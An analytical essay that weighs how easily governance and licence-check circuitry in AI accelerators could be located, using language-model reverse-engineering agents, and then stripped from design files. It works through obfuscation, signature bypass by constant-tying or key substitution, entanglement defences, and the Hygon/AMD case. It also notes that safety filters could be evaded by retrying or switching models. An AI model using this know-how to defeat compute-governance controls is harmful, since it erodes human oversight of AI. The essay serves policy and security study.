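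The way LOCA divides the netlist seems to explain much of this. An agent given the whole netlist, the same checker and a similar budget succeeded in only three of 21 sessions. Efe and colleagues also tried four other ways of dividing a netlist, some of which produced pieces of similar size, but none led to a recovery. Presumably a model can recognise a counter from its complete logic, but not from half of that logic mixed with half of something else.

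LOCA's advantage was smaller on five circuits that the team had not used in developing it. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts when given the whole netlist and in 13 of 15 with LOCA. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in 34 of 50 and 14 of 15, respectively. LOCA may make less difference for better models.

The models might also have memorized public circuits from their training data. To test this, Efe and colleagues changed the behaviour of a public serial controller in four places. Given the whole netlist, Sonnet had recovered the original in four of five attempts, but with the altered version it only copied the gates in all five. Haiku with LOCA recovered the altered version in all three runs. This is one of the more important results for a stolen accelerator, because no model will have been trained on its design.

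Larger circuits were harder to recover. The largest that the final version of LOCA recovered had 4,909 gates, and it succeeded in one of four runs. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate subset of Intel's 80386, a 1980s processor, in one of two runs, at a median cost of about $25. That case is not included in the count of 17 out of 21. Size was not the only obstacle, since Haiku failed to recover a 111-gate controller in ten runs and Sonnet failed in three, while GPT-6.1-sol recovered it every time.

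One of the failures was a DES encryption circuit of 3,375 gates. Sonnet tried three times to recover it, and its best proven version removed only 39% of the Boolean operators. This is weak reassurance for anyone relying on a cryptographic check, because a searcher only needs to recognise the cipher, and the S-boxes that make it hard to shorten also make it easy to spot.

Readable code seems to make a circuit easier to understand. Efe and colleagues asked Haiku questions about 42 equivalent versions of one circuit, ranging from raw gates to the designer's own RTL. Haiku answered 44% of the questions correctly for the versions closest to raw gates, and 82–87% for versions with at least 40% of the operators removed. The test covered only one small circuit and one model.

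*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with circuits without registers, whose outputs depend only on their present inputs. Its system also combines a language model with specialised tools and a separate checker. It recovered all 30 netlists from a 2022 design contest and proved every one equivalent, while two earlier tools without language models managed 23 and 26. The largest netlist had 91,584 gates but was just a sum of 13 products, so regular arithmetic can be easier to read than its gate count suggests.

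In a second test, Tang and colleagues supplied complete input-output tables for 100 small functions, half of them involving the low-precision floating-point numbers common in AI. The system produced correct RTL for all 100, though for 20 it found only Boolean formulas with no recognisable arithmetic. The same model without the specialised tools got 81 right. RTLREX could not recover a whole licence checker, because a checker needs registers to store information such as whether the last permit was valid. RTLREX could still help identify the arithmetic around the checker, which the analyst can then set aside.

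In the published case closest to an accelerator, Zhou and colleagues built a small circuit for softmax, the step in a language model that turns scores into probabilities. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the circuit's layout, and in under ten minutes the model wrote RTL that matched the original on every output over more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. The circuit had about 1,900 gates and used an openly published process design kit.

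Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-sol on the switching circuit with eight planted faults, starting from either the layout or the netlist. It passed in two of four valid runs from the layout and three of five from the netlist, which is too few runs to conclude much from the pass rates. Starting from the layout took modestly more effort, with about 27% more turns and a median of 37 minutes instead of 25.

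However, passing this test did not always require understanding the gates. In one version of the task, a third of the agent's actions involved analysing the netlist. After the instructions changed, that share fell to 2%, because the agent wrote its own model from the specification and compared it with the netlist in simulation. It still passed about as often. A thief without a specification could not use this method, so the pass rates may overstate how well such a thief would do.

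The model provider's safety filters also stopped seven of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs on the fault-finding tasks. The same instructions got through in other runs, and no filter stopped any of the 70 runs with DeepSeek-flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such filters might delay someone searching for a governance block, but that person could try again or switch models.

### Obfuscation without a key

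A designer could try to hide the governance block by scrambling the netlist without changing what it does. Software can rebuild the same function from different gates, move or duplicate registers, or give signals misleading names. The files still contain everything needed to work out the function, whereas with logic locking they lack a key.

Zhou and colleagues found no measurable effect from two such methods. GPT-6.1-sol passed the fault-finding task in three of four valid runs with each method, compared with two of five on the plain netlist. When DeepSeek-flash had to repair a faulty netlist, it fixed an average of 7.5 to 7.8 of the eight faults whether or not the netlist was scrambled.

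This is weak evidence that obfuscation does nothing. Of the 148 runs that Zhou and colleagues launched, 101 were valid, leaving four to ten for most conditions. Even if scrambling had made GPT-6.1-sol fail all four of its runs, the difference from two passes in five would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.44). The repair scores are more informative because a large effect would have shown up in them, but they were so close to the maximum that a small one could have gone unnoticed. In both tasks the agents also had a specification, which a thief might lack.

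The results from Efe and colleagues support the same conclusion. They tried five kinds of scrambling on three circuits, and Haiku with LOCA succeeded in 35 of 39 runs (90%), compared with 26 of 30 (87%) on the unprotected versions. The team's safeguard against cheating had stopped three of the four failed runs.

Scrambling did work once, but only against the simpler method of giving the model the whole netlist in a plain prompt. When Efe and colleagues changed how an audio interface encoded the contents of its registers, Haiku's success with that method fell from ten in ten to one in ten. With LOCA, the same model recovered the changed version in all five runs. Scrambling is therefore a poor way to protect a chip design that may be worth stealing for years, because a better method can defeat it even with the same model.

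Efe and colleagues had more success hiding what individual gates do, which chipmakers can do by making different gates look alike under a microscope. Even for a circuit of 43 gates, 379 possible interpretations remained after simulation ruled out the rest. This could hinder someone who photographs finished chips, but it should do little against someone with a complete layout, because the fab needs the real details to make the gates work.

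### From thousands of gates to billions of transistors

None of the three papers comes close to showing that a language model can read a whole accelerator. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. A simple gate takes about four, so the 20,794 gates of the 80386 subset come to roughly 83,000 transistors, about a millionth of an H100. Even the largest arithmetic circuit that Tang and colleagues recovered is less than 1/200,000 of an H100.

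Much of an accelerator consists of repeated circuitry, though. The full H100 design contains 144 copies of one processor core, and each core consists largely of four similar quarters. Engineers generally draw such a core once and then copy it, so the copies are easy to recognise in a layout. If three-quarters of the transistors are in the cores, a quarter of one core has about 100 million transistors, or 26 million gates. Understanding that quarter is enough to understand most of the chip's arithmetic. The quarter is still about 1,250 times the size of the 80386 subset, although some of it is memory, which is easy to recognise.

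The price of running the models may not be the main obstacle. At the 80386 subset's rate of about $25 for 20,794 gates, 26 million gates would cost around $32,000. This figure is very rough, because one of the two runs failed and costs may not grow in proportion to size. Each LOCA agent sees only a small piece of the design, so a larger chip mainly needs more agents. The proof that the assembled RTL matches the complete netlist is harder to scale up, and Efe and colleagues say it limits the size of design they can handle. But someone who only wants to find the governance block does not need a proof for the whole chip.

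A self-contained block would more likely be near the security processor, alongside the cache, memory controllers and links, than in the repeated cores. Software can set aside circuits that occur many times, which leaves the analyst much less to read. A well-funded team with a complete netlist, current models and a few experienced people could probably find such a block, though nobody has publicly done so on a modern accelerator. Being sure that there isn't a second check elsewhere would take far longer, because the team would have to understand every circuit that can stop or corrupt the chip's work.

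If designers spread the governance circuitry through the cores, as in the most distributed of Ansari's three options, the analyst can no longer set the repeated logic aside and has to read at least one core closely. But if the cores are identical, finding the circuitry in one reveals where it is in the other 143. The designers could prevent this by making every core different, but they would then have to design and test each one separately.

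## Taking the circuits out and proving that the chip still works

There is a simple argument that engineers can remove the governance block once they have found it. The chip's output is a function f(x, g), where x is the ordinary inputs (data and instructions) and g is a single bit that the block sets to 1 when use is authorised and 0 when it isn't. If an engineer disconnects the block and ties g permanently to 1, the remaining circuit computes f(x, 1) for anyone, which is what the original computes for a customer with a valid licence.

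### A two-gate example

The smallest useful example has two gates. An XOR gate takes two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 if they differ, which gives the last binary digit of their sum. An AND gate takes that digit and a third bit, g, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. The circuit's output is f = (a XOR b) AND g.

| a | b | Output when g = 0 | Output when g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
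| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When g is 0, the output is 0 whatever a and b are, so the adder is useless. When g is 1, every row gives the correct digit and the AND gate does nothing. Synthesis software routinely looks for gates that have no effect. If the engineer changes one connection so that g is always 1, the software replaces the AND gate with a wire. It then deletes the signature checker and the timer that used to compute g, because nothing uses them any more.

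Other kinds of control fit the same pattern. In a usage meter, g is the result of comparing the count with the limit. If a licence allows full speed, half speed or nothing, g has three values and the engineer picks the least restrictive. A chip with many separate checks has a g for each, and the engineer has to fix the value of every one, because one left at 0 might still stop the chip.

The argument assumes that someone reading the design files can tell which signal carries the authorisation and which value lets work continue. It also assumes that the files contain everything needed to implement f(x, 1). The second assumption holds for a yes-or-no check, because "yes" is just a 1. It fails if authorisation supplies a value that the chip computes with, such as a secret key, or if an essential part of the chip comes from somewhere else.

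A check can easily satisfy both. For example, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a small security block with a counter of permitted operations, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, a regulator signs a licence for that number, and a valid licence raises the counter. Each operation lowers the counter by one, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls. Here g is 1 whenever the counter is above zero, and the rest of the block serves to produce that bit.

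The main version of this block stores no secret. Petrie counts this as a strength because an attacker who probes the chip finds nothing to steal, but it also means that someone with the design files is missing nothing. Petrie would put thousands of these blocks in each chip. That makes removing them more work, but each block still satisfies both premises.

### Removing a separate guarantee processor

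*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second of the three flexHEG reports, considers making the guarantee processor a plug-in device, a separate small chip (chiplet) in the accelerator's package, or part of a larger chip. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 processor cores on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. That would make it a substantial piece of hardware, but how hard it is to remove depends much more on its connections to the accelerator than on its size.

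A plug-in guarantee processor is the easiest to remove, because the buyer doesn't have to install it. If the accelerator waits for a reply from it before starting, the engineers also have to build that reply into the design. A chiplet is similar. It connects to the accelerator through contacts on the accelerator's edge, and the engineers have to supply whatever signals the accelerator expects there.

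Petrie and Aarne see an advantage in putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's main chip. The processor and the accelerator then share a set of masks, so nobody can divert accelerators from the supply chain before a factory adds the processor. This protection applies to chips made from the original masks. An altered design needs new masks anyway, and the engineers can leave the guarantee processor off them.

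The hardest version to remove is the one Petrie and Aarne call the interlock, in which all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor or through a buffer that it can read. Deleting the interlock would cut the accelerator off from its neighbours, so the engineers have to replace it with something that passes on the same data in the right format and without too much delay. This takes real design work, though of a kind that networking engineers do all the time. If the guarantee processors also encrypt traffic between accelerators, the engineers can drop the encryption, because the chips at both ends will come from the altered design.

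Petrie and Aarne suggest building the interlock into the network interface controller, which links each accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Buyers can already replace this part with another company's, and Petrie and Aarne note that Amazon does so in its systems based on Nvidia's NVL72 rack. A government could therefore add an interlock without much help from Nvidia, but a buyer could just as easily install a controller that lacks one.

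Petrie and Aarne note that hardware spread throughout an accelerator might be harder to disable physically, but also harder to audit and to reuse in other accelerators. They suggest dedicated blocks with published designs as a possible solution, though these would be as easy to cut out as any other standardised module.

### Licence checks in firmware

A licence check in firmware may not require any change to the accelerator's main circuits. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would let an existing accelerator keep working only if the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorised it. The firmware could run on processors already on the chip. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small ones on each GPU, including one with access to everything else on the chip.

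On a finished chip, the signature check at start-up (secure boot) stops the owner from loading firmware that lacks the licence check. Petrie and Aarne say the most common physical attack disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, and there are common defences against this. Someone having new chips made doesn't need this attack, because they choose which signing keys the chips accept.

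Anyone who removes the circuits from a leaked chip design still needs working firmware, which the leak may not include. Petrie and Aarne consider using this need for firmware to protect chips against tampering. The chip would store its firmware, or the finely tuned settings it needs to run, in encrypted form, and tampering would destroy the key. They concede that this may not stop a sophisticated adversary, who would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock every device, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

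### Why an unforgeable signature does not help

Most licence proposals rely on digital signatures, which are very hard to forge. To check a signature σ on a licence m, the chip uses the regulator's public key, pk, to compute Verify(pk, m, σ), which is 1 if the signature is genuine and 0 if not. The scheme is unforgeable if nobody without the regulator's private key can feasibly produce a new licence and signature for which Verify returns 1.

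This guarantee covers the inputs to Verify, but the chip acts on its output. An engineer can replace that output with a constant 1 without forging anything. A longer key or a better algorithm would not prevent this, because the altered chip never runs the algorithm.

The same applies to the other cryptographic defences around a licence. Petrie's blocks use a fresh 128-bit random number for each licence, so that nobody can reuse an old licence. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵. Petrie also recommends using several algorithms, some of them resistant to quantum computers, in case one proves weak. These are good defences against someone trying to deceive the check, but they don't help if the check has been removed from the design.

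An engineer could also keep the check and change whose licences it accepts. Petrie would hardwire the regulator's public key into the circuit to reduce the risk of misconfiguration after manufacture. That key is a constant in the design files, so anyone who edits the files can substitute their own key and sign their own licences. By Petrie's estimate, even 10,000 governance blocks would occupy only about 0.5% of an H100, so keeping them would waste little space. Keeping the blocks would also leave the chip's behaviour almost unchanged, which matters a lot for testing.

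Signatures help when someone outside the chip checks them, as in attestation, because editing the design can't add a key to the manufacturer's list.

### One edit for every chip

Suppose that changing and testing the design costs *F* in total, that the buyer makes *n* chips, and that tampering with one finished chip costs *t*. Stripping adds *F/n* to the cost of each chip and tampering adds *t*, so stripping is cheaper if *n* is greater than *F/t*.

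The main adversary in Petrie's paper is a secret project with perhaps $1 billion, and the aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That budget is $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. If removing the circuits from a design also cost $1 billion, a figure chosen only for comparison, it would add $10,000 per chip for a run of 100,000 chips and $1,000 per chip for a run of a million.

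The defences in Petrie's paper mostly raise *t*. An attacker would edit a finished chip with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Because each chip would have thousands of security blocks, Petrie expects an attacker to need thousands of precise edits per chip. At 1,000 edits each, 10,000 chips would require ten million edits. An attacker with the design files could make the 1,000 edits once, before manufacture, and they would apply to all 10,000 chips.

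Petrie proposes audits and taking apart a sample of finished chips to guard against an adversary who corrupts the design itself, but a fab outside the rules does not let inspectors in.

The fixed cost still deters some buyers, because someone who wants only a few hundred chips would pay an enormous sum for each. The work also has to be repeated for every generation of accelerator, with a new leak or licence each time, so a buyer who removes the circuits from one design gets a chip that soon falls behind.

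### What the engineers have to test again

Deleting a self-contained block might take a few days if the source code is readable. Most of the effort goes into verifying that the altered chip still works, because a mistake may not show until the chips come back from the fab.

Testing starts with the circuits that used the licence signal. If the design combines that signal with the ordinary reasons for pausing an arithmetic unit, an engineer who holds the combined signal constant, rather than just the licence input, gets a chip whose arithmetic units never pause. The chip might pass a short simulation and then overheat in use.

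The block may also share parts with the rest of the chip. If its random-number generator supplies the encryption keys for the accelerator's links, deleting the generator breaks the links. The accelerator's management software may check the block's status at start-up and wait indefinitely if it gets no reply.

Removing the governance block can also break the manufacturing tests. Engineers usually connect a chip's flip-flops into long chains so a test machine can load values into them and read the results. If some of those flip-flops belong to the governance block, removing them breaks or shortens a chain, and the old test patterns no longer match it. Someone who starts from RTL can have the design software build new chains, but someone editing a netlist or a layout has to repair the existing ones.

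Testing the circuits next to the edit isn't enough. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how interactions between a product's parts can make it fail even when a block is correct, formal proofs succeed and software starts up in an emulator. These interactions often involve firmware, power and error recovery, which a licence check is also likely to touch.

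### What a proof of equivalence leaves open

Engineers routinely use software to prove that two circuits are equivalent, for example to confirm that synthesis has not changed what a design does. As expected, this proof fails after the governance circuitry is removed, because the altered chip is meant to keep working when g is 0, while the original stops.

The engineers can instead hold g at 1 in the original circuit and prove that the altered circuit, f′, matches it, so that f′(x) = f(x, 1) for every x. In the two-gate example, this means checking four rows of the table. On an accelerator, the software compares the designs register by register, so it can quickly confirm that everything outside the edited area is unchanged, which catches many careless mistakes.

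But it doesn't establish that f(x, 1) is a working chip. A chip has memory, so its next state depends on its present state as well as its inputs:

s(t + 1) = δ(s(t), x(t), g(t))

In the original design, g is 0 at power-on and becomes 1 when the first licence arrives. Holding g at 1 from the start can put the chip into states that the original never entered and that its makers had no reason to test.

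Suppose the chip's memory takes a few milliseconds to calibrate after power-on, and checking a licence always takes longer. The licence check then keeps the arithmetic units off until the memory is ready, although nobody planned it as a safeguard. In the altered chip, the units start immediately and read invalid data. The proof is still valid, because the original chip would fail in the same way with g held at 1 from the first tick. The engineers could fix the fault by adding a short delay, but they would first have to discover that the chip needs one.

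Equivalence proofs also don't cover the chip's physical behaviour, including whether signals arrive in time, how much power it draws and how hot it gets. A new layout can change all of these.

### Working without the original tests

Replacing a missing test suite could take a lot of work. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey run with Wilson Research Group, found that verification took up roughly half of project time.

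Rebuilding the tests shouldn't take that long, though. Much of the designers' time went into finding and fixing faults, and the fixes are already in the source code. The engineers mainly need to catch faults they introduce themselves, but without the original tests they may not know which situations to simulate.

The speed of simulation and emulation limits how much they can test. Software simulation of a whole accelerator runs at least a million times slower than the chip, so simulating one second of the chip's work takes more than eleven days. That is too slow to find a fault that appears only after an hour of training a model. Chip companies use emulators, large machines that imitate a chip in hardware, but these are expensive, made by only a few companies, and still far slower than the chip.

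A buyer who intends to run only their own AI models can accept a lower standard. Nvidia has to satisfy thousands of customers with different software, while this buyer can skip features such as graphics or sharing one chip among several users. The buyer's programmers can also avoid any instruction that turns out to be faulty, so a state programme may accept a chip with many known faults.

AI tools may also reduce the cost. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants said they used AI for verification beyond pilot projects, although only 9.0% called it broadly integrated. The leading uses were debugging, writing tests, and measuring how much of a design the tests cover, all jobs that someone without the original test suite would face. These figures measure adoption and are little evidence of how much work AI saves.

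### Failed tape-outs

If testing misses a serious fault, the engineers learn about it when the first chips arrive. They then have to find the cause in a laboratory, correct the design, pay for new masks and wait months for more wafers. Sometimes they can repair the fault by connecting spare gates included in the design, which changes only the wiring and lets them reuse the masks for the transistor layers. A fault that needs new transistors can require a complete new set of masks.

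Most custom chip projects need more than one attempt. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, wrote that only 5% of those working on custom chips reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024.

First-attempt success has also fallen over the longer term. About 30% of projects succeeded over two decades, and 24% in 2022 (Siemens EDA, 2022). Foster told Semiconductor Engineering, in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, that the share of projects behind schedule had risen from about two-thirds to 75% in the 2024 survey. Siemens changed how it recruited participants that year, so comparisons with earlier surveys are less reliable than the comparison between 2024 and 2026.

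Of the 2026 survey's 604 participants, 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is 16 people, and the margin of sampling error is about plus or minus 2.4 percentage points, which is too small to explain the fall from 14.4%. A change in who answered might explain some of it, since projects for processors and AI accelerators were especially well represented. Siemens also sells verification software, so it benefits if companies worry about these numbers. Foster does not blame any single cause, and says the survey can't establish one.

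For a stripped accelerator, 5% is probably too pessimistic. Most of these projects were making a new design for the first time, while the stolen or licensed design already works in finished chips. In the 2022 survey, errors in logic or function were the leading cause of new attempts, and the original designers have already corrected most of those in this design. If the non-participating fab could reproduce the original process, a small edit might well work the first time. If the engineers have to redraw the chip for a different process, they take on many of the risks of a new design without help from the people who know the old one best.

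### Hygon and AMD

The best-documented case of a licensee replacing security circuits and firmware in an advanced processor is Hygon, the Chinese company that sells chips based on AMD's first-generation Zen design. The licensed design was complicated, and the chip worked after the change. However, Hygon's chips are general-purpose server processors rather than AI accelerators, and the functions it replaced were not governance controls.

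AMD made the deal in 2016. *China Begins Domestic Production of AMD Server CPUs* (Feldman, 2018) reports that the deal brought in $293 million plus royalties. AMD and its Chinese partners set up two companies. AMD owned 51% of HMC and 30% of Hygon, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*.

The split limited what Hygon received. *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* (Cutress and Wilson, 2020) reports that HMC held the licensed design and sent Hygon floorplans, which show where the parts of a chip lie, but not the RTL. Hygon requested changes, and HMC made those that AMD's engineers there approved. HMC then ordered the silicon from GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, and sold it to Hygon, which packaged it in China. Feldman's headline about domestic production was therefore wrong about fabrication, the most difficult step.

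The clearest change was to a feature called SEV, which encrypts the memory of virtual machines so that other software on the same server can't read it. AMD's version uses international standards such as RSA and AES. Hygon's version used the Chinese national algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 instead, according to *Add Hygon SEV support*, a proposal by Hygon engineer Feng (2019) to support the company's chips in Linux. It kept AMD's sequence of steps and most of AMD's code, and added three commands because SM2 exchanges keys differently. Feng (2021) described the software interface of a later version, called CSV, as fully compatible with SEV. Hygon had replaced the cryptography and left its connections to everything else nearly unchanged, which is also the easiest way to neutralise a governance block.

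It is less clear who took out the original cryptography. The Wall Street Journal reported that AMD removed encryption from the design before offering it to China, according to Engadget's *AMD denies improperly sharing CPU tech with China* (2019). If so, AMD, the licensor, removed the original cryptography and Hygon added the replacement.

Cutress and Wilson found two other differences. Many common floating-point instructions ran at half the speed of AMD's own chips, and they suspected that AMD had slowed them to satisfy export rules. They also found no support for AES instructions, but this is doubtful. According to a patch description that GnuPG (2026) circulated on a mailing list in January, Hygon processors have the same AES instructions as AMD's Zen, and software had ignored them because it recognised only Intel and AMD as makers. Cutress and Wilson may have run into a similar problem,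 since some of their test programs failed to identify the chips. Alternatively, the patch might refer to a later generation of chips.

In June 2019 the United States put Hygon on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. AMD stopped providing technical help. It defended the deal in a statement printed in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*. AMD said the Commerce Department had told it beforehand that the technology was not restricted. It also said it had put protections in place to stop anyone from misusing the technology or reverse engineering it to develop future processors.

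Hygon nevertheless continued the product line. It told investors that it had developed the later products itself after AMD withdrew and was still complying with the licence (Hygon, 2022). Its account and AMD's could both be true, because the licence may have allowed Hygon to develop later products on its own.

By the fourth generation, Hygon's chips had several of the company's own security features. *Support PSP identification for Hygon 4th CPU and print secure features*, by hanliyang, added a list of them to the messages that Linux prints at start-up. One Hygon security module runs as firmware on the chip's internal security processor, as chench00 explained in notes for a *linux* driver. A firmware licence check would run on this kind of processor, and a licensee that writes the processor's firmware could leave the check out.

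Hygon's first generation of chips is a weak precedent for removing governance circuitry, because AMD's engineers had to approve the changes, an established American manufacturer made the chips, and nobody had designed the original functions to resist removal. The later generations are a closer precedent because Hygon worked without AMD, but it still relied on outside fabs and had no governance block to remove.

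They do give a rough idea of the kind of organisation such independence requires. Hygon's *Prospectus for an Initial Public Offering on the STAR Market*, a 2021 draft, lists 940 research and development staff and 3.19 billion yuan (somewhat under $500 million) of research and development spending from 2018 to 2020. That paid for new generations of processors and Hygon's first AI accelerators, so removing one block from a finished design should need far fewer people. But a buyer without such a team would struggle to find out why the first altered chips didn't work.

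## Tying the governance circuits to the chip's core functions

A designer who expects someone to edit the files can make the chip's ordinary functions depend on the governance block. The aim is to make removing the block take months of redesign instead of a few days of editing. This dependence, called entanglement, ranges from a block that the rest of the chip could do without to a licence that shares stored numbers with circuits the chip needs to run.

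### Four degrees of entanglement

Data-routing switches are a good example because an accelerator contains many of them and the simplest kind does very little. It reads the first bit of a packet's address, *a*, and sends the packet left if the bit is 0 and right if it is 1.

A block separate from the switch, such as one that signs reports about the chip's use, has no part in routing. If engineers delete it, the switch works as before, and they only have to supply any status reply that other circuits wait for. According to Intel, its Partner Security Engine is a block of this type, which holds secrets unique to each device but has no role in controlling how the whole chip starts up.

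A gating block lets the switch send a packet only when (ready AND *v*) is 1, where *v* is 1 while the licence is valid. Engineers can hold *v* at 1, as in the two-gate adder, without rebuilding anything.

A working block does the routing itself. It takes in the address bit *a* and produces two signals, right = *a* AND *v* and left = (NOT *a*) AND *v*. If engineers delete the block, packets have no route, so the engineers need to add a new switch. This one would need only a wire and an inverter, to give right = *a* and left = NOT *a*. A block with a harder job would take longer to replace.

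In merged control, the switch and the licence share the same stored numbers. Switches usually count the free slots in the next buffer so that they never send a packet it has no room for. Suppose the buffer has eight slots. The count starts at eight, falls by one whenever a packet leaves, and rises by one whenever the buffer frees a slot. The designers could make the count fall by an extra one after every million packets, and let only a valid licence restore those extra losses. Without a licence, the switch would stop after eight million packets. An engineer who held the count at eight would make the switch send packets into a full buffer and lose them. The engineer has to work out which changes to the count belong to routing and which to the licence, and then rewrite the counter.

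An engineer may still be able to take a shortcut by finding the signal that carries the result of the licence check and holding it at 1, so that the count always recovers. Merged control is therefore hardest to remove for someone who has only a netlist and can't tell where the check ends and the switch begins.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to merged control, with four throttles inside a GPU's memory system that would slow a misbehaving AI model without shutting down the chip. Three act on the L2 cache, a memory that all the cores share, by limiting how much of it new data can use, delaying requests to it, or spacing out its replies. The fourth limits access to the memory inside each core. In simulations of Nvidia's A100, cutting the usable cache to an eighth slowed the matrix multiplication used in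 reading a prompt by 80%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the multiplication used in generating text by the same amount. None of the throttles needs many more than 10,000 flip-flops.

These throttles lie deep in the GPU's control logic, but each has an input that selects how hard to throttle. An engineer who holds that input at "full speed" gets an ordinary GPU, so for the purpose of stripping, the throttles are only gating blocks. Ma and colleagues built them from mechanisms that processors already use because those take little effort to design and verify, but this also makes them easy for a remover to understand. Their threat model, however, assumes that nobody can alter the hardware.

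### Petrie's security blocks

Petrie's off-switch, which Ansari calls the most detailed design of its kind, would put thousands of working blocks in each chip. The blocks would need regular permission to keep running, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that may be offline, shielded and in an unknown place.

Each block generates its own random number, or nonce. Other circuits on the chip, perhaps one of the small processors already there, collect the nonces. The chip's owner sends them to the regulator, who returns a signed licence for each one. Each block checks its licence using ECDSA, a common signature algorithm based on elliptic curves, and if the licence is valid, adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. The circuits that carry the licences don't have to be secure, because a block rejects any licence that someone has altered.

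Each block also performs a small task that the chip needs. Petrie suggests addition or, as a minimal example, the one-bit routing switch. If one block's allowance runs out, its part of the calculation fails and the overall result is wrong, even if every other block still has permission. An attacker with a finished chip therefore has to defeat most of the blocks without disrupting the tasks they perform.

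A compact ECDSA circuit takes about 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the block. The random-number generator can be as small as 70 transistors, and the switch needs only a handful. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, which is the 0.5% mentioned earlier. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight limit once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. But even if this protection tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

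Petrie would also include other kinds of block, in case one kind has an unknown weakness. One replaces the random number with a counter stored in antifuses, tiny links that the chip can set only once. Daily licences for five years would use about 2,000 antifuses. Another replaces public-key signatures with a secret key that the block shares with the regulator.

A third kind of block uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the values of 50 bits that the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess roughly 25 bits of the next licence. Guessing them would take about 2²⁵ tries, or about a year at one try per second.

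### When the attacker edits the design

Petrie's threat model focuses on people who hold finished chips. Most of the defences don't work against someone who can change the design before manufacture.

| Petrie's defence | Against someone with finished chips | Against someone editing the design |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of independent blocks | Thousands of edits on every chip | One edit to the code that describes the block |
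| No secret stored in the main kind of block | Nothing to extract | Nothing missing from the files |
| Public key fixed in the circuit | Nobody can change it after manufacture | A constant that an engineer can replace |
| Check placed right next to the task it controls | Editing one may destroy the other | Usually separate lines of source code |
| Several allowance counters in each block | Several edits per block | A few more lines to change |
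| Detectors for voltage attacks | An attack resets the allowance | No need for a voltage attack |
| Several kinds of block | No single flaw unlocks the chip | A separate edit for each kind |
| Taking apart and imaging sampled chips | Can expose a corrupted production run | Works only with access to the fab's output |

The check and the task are close together only in the layout. Petrie's design is a working block in silicon, but in the source code the task probably depends on one condition, that the allowance is above zero. An engineer can make that condition always true without changing the adder or switch, and the design software then applies the change to every copy.

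An engineer who has only the netlist must change each copy separately, though a program can do this once the engineer understands one of them. The redundancy that protects a finished chip would also make the blocks easier to find in the design files, because ten thousand blocks contain about 90 million gates of nearly identical cryptography and 10,000 random-number generators.

Blocks that store secrets don't help either. A manufacturer writes the secrets into each chip after fabrication, so whoever orders the new chips can choose those secrets.

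Ansari similarly regards a change during design or manufacture as the more serious threat from states, because it affects a whole production run. Even a state can't realistically edit thousands of finished chips one at a time.

### Varied blocks and hidden dependencies

A defender of entanglement could object that this test is unfair, since Petrie did not design the blocks mainly to resist an attacker who has the design files. A designer with that goal could start by making the blocks different from one another.

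Using many kinds of block would probably add more work for the designer than for the remover. If there were 100 kinds, each with its own check and its own task, the honest designer would have to write and verify all 100, while the remover would only need to find the condition that enables each one. Petrie suggests generating several physical layouts from the same source code, but that wouldn't hinder someone who has the source, so the code itself would have to differ.

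Hidden dependencies are a better defence. The designer might use a governance block's timer to refresh a buffer elsewhere, or its random numbers to spread traffic between two links, and leave this out of the documents. Deleting the block would then break something that looks unrelated. If there are *m* such dependencies and the engineers miss each one with probability *q*, they find them all with probability (1 − *q*)ᵐ. With a 1% chance of missing each, that is 37% for 100 dependencies and 5% for 300. This assumes that the misses are independent, which overstates the defence's strength, because a method that finds one dependency will tend to find others like it.

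The engineers would catch many of their mistakes in simulation, where each sets them back little. The mistakes most damaging to them would appear only after hours at full speed, when the altered chips are already back from the fab. The original chip's designer could aim for dependencies that cause these late failures when broken, and the added risk of a failed tape-out may be the main benefit of entanglement.

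That risk deters some buyers more than others. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) points out that a fab selling illicit copies of a chip doesn't have to validate them extensively. But those copies come from a layout that already works. Someone who alters an accelerator's design and trains models on thousands of the resulting chips needs them to calculate correctly, and can't skip validation as easily.

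Engineers can avoid most hidden dependencies by leaving the circuitry in place and replacing only the regulator's public key with their own, because the timers and random numbers then still work. The designer could also use bits of the key for other purposes, but the engineers could keep the old key for those and give the new one only to the licence check. This is a small edit in readable source code, however entangled the circuits are. In a netlist, synthesis may have absorbed the key into the surrounding gates, which makes it much harder to find and replace.

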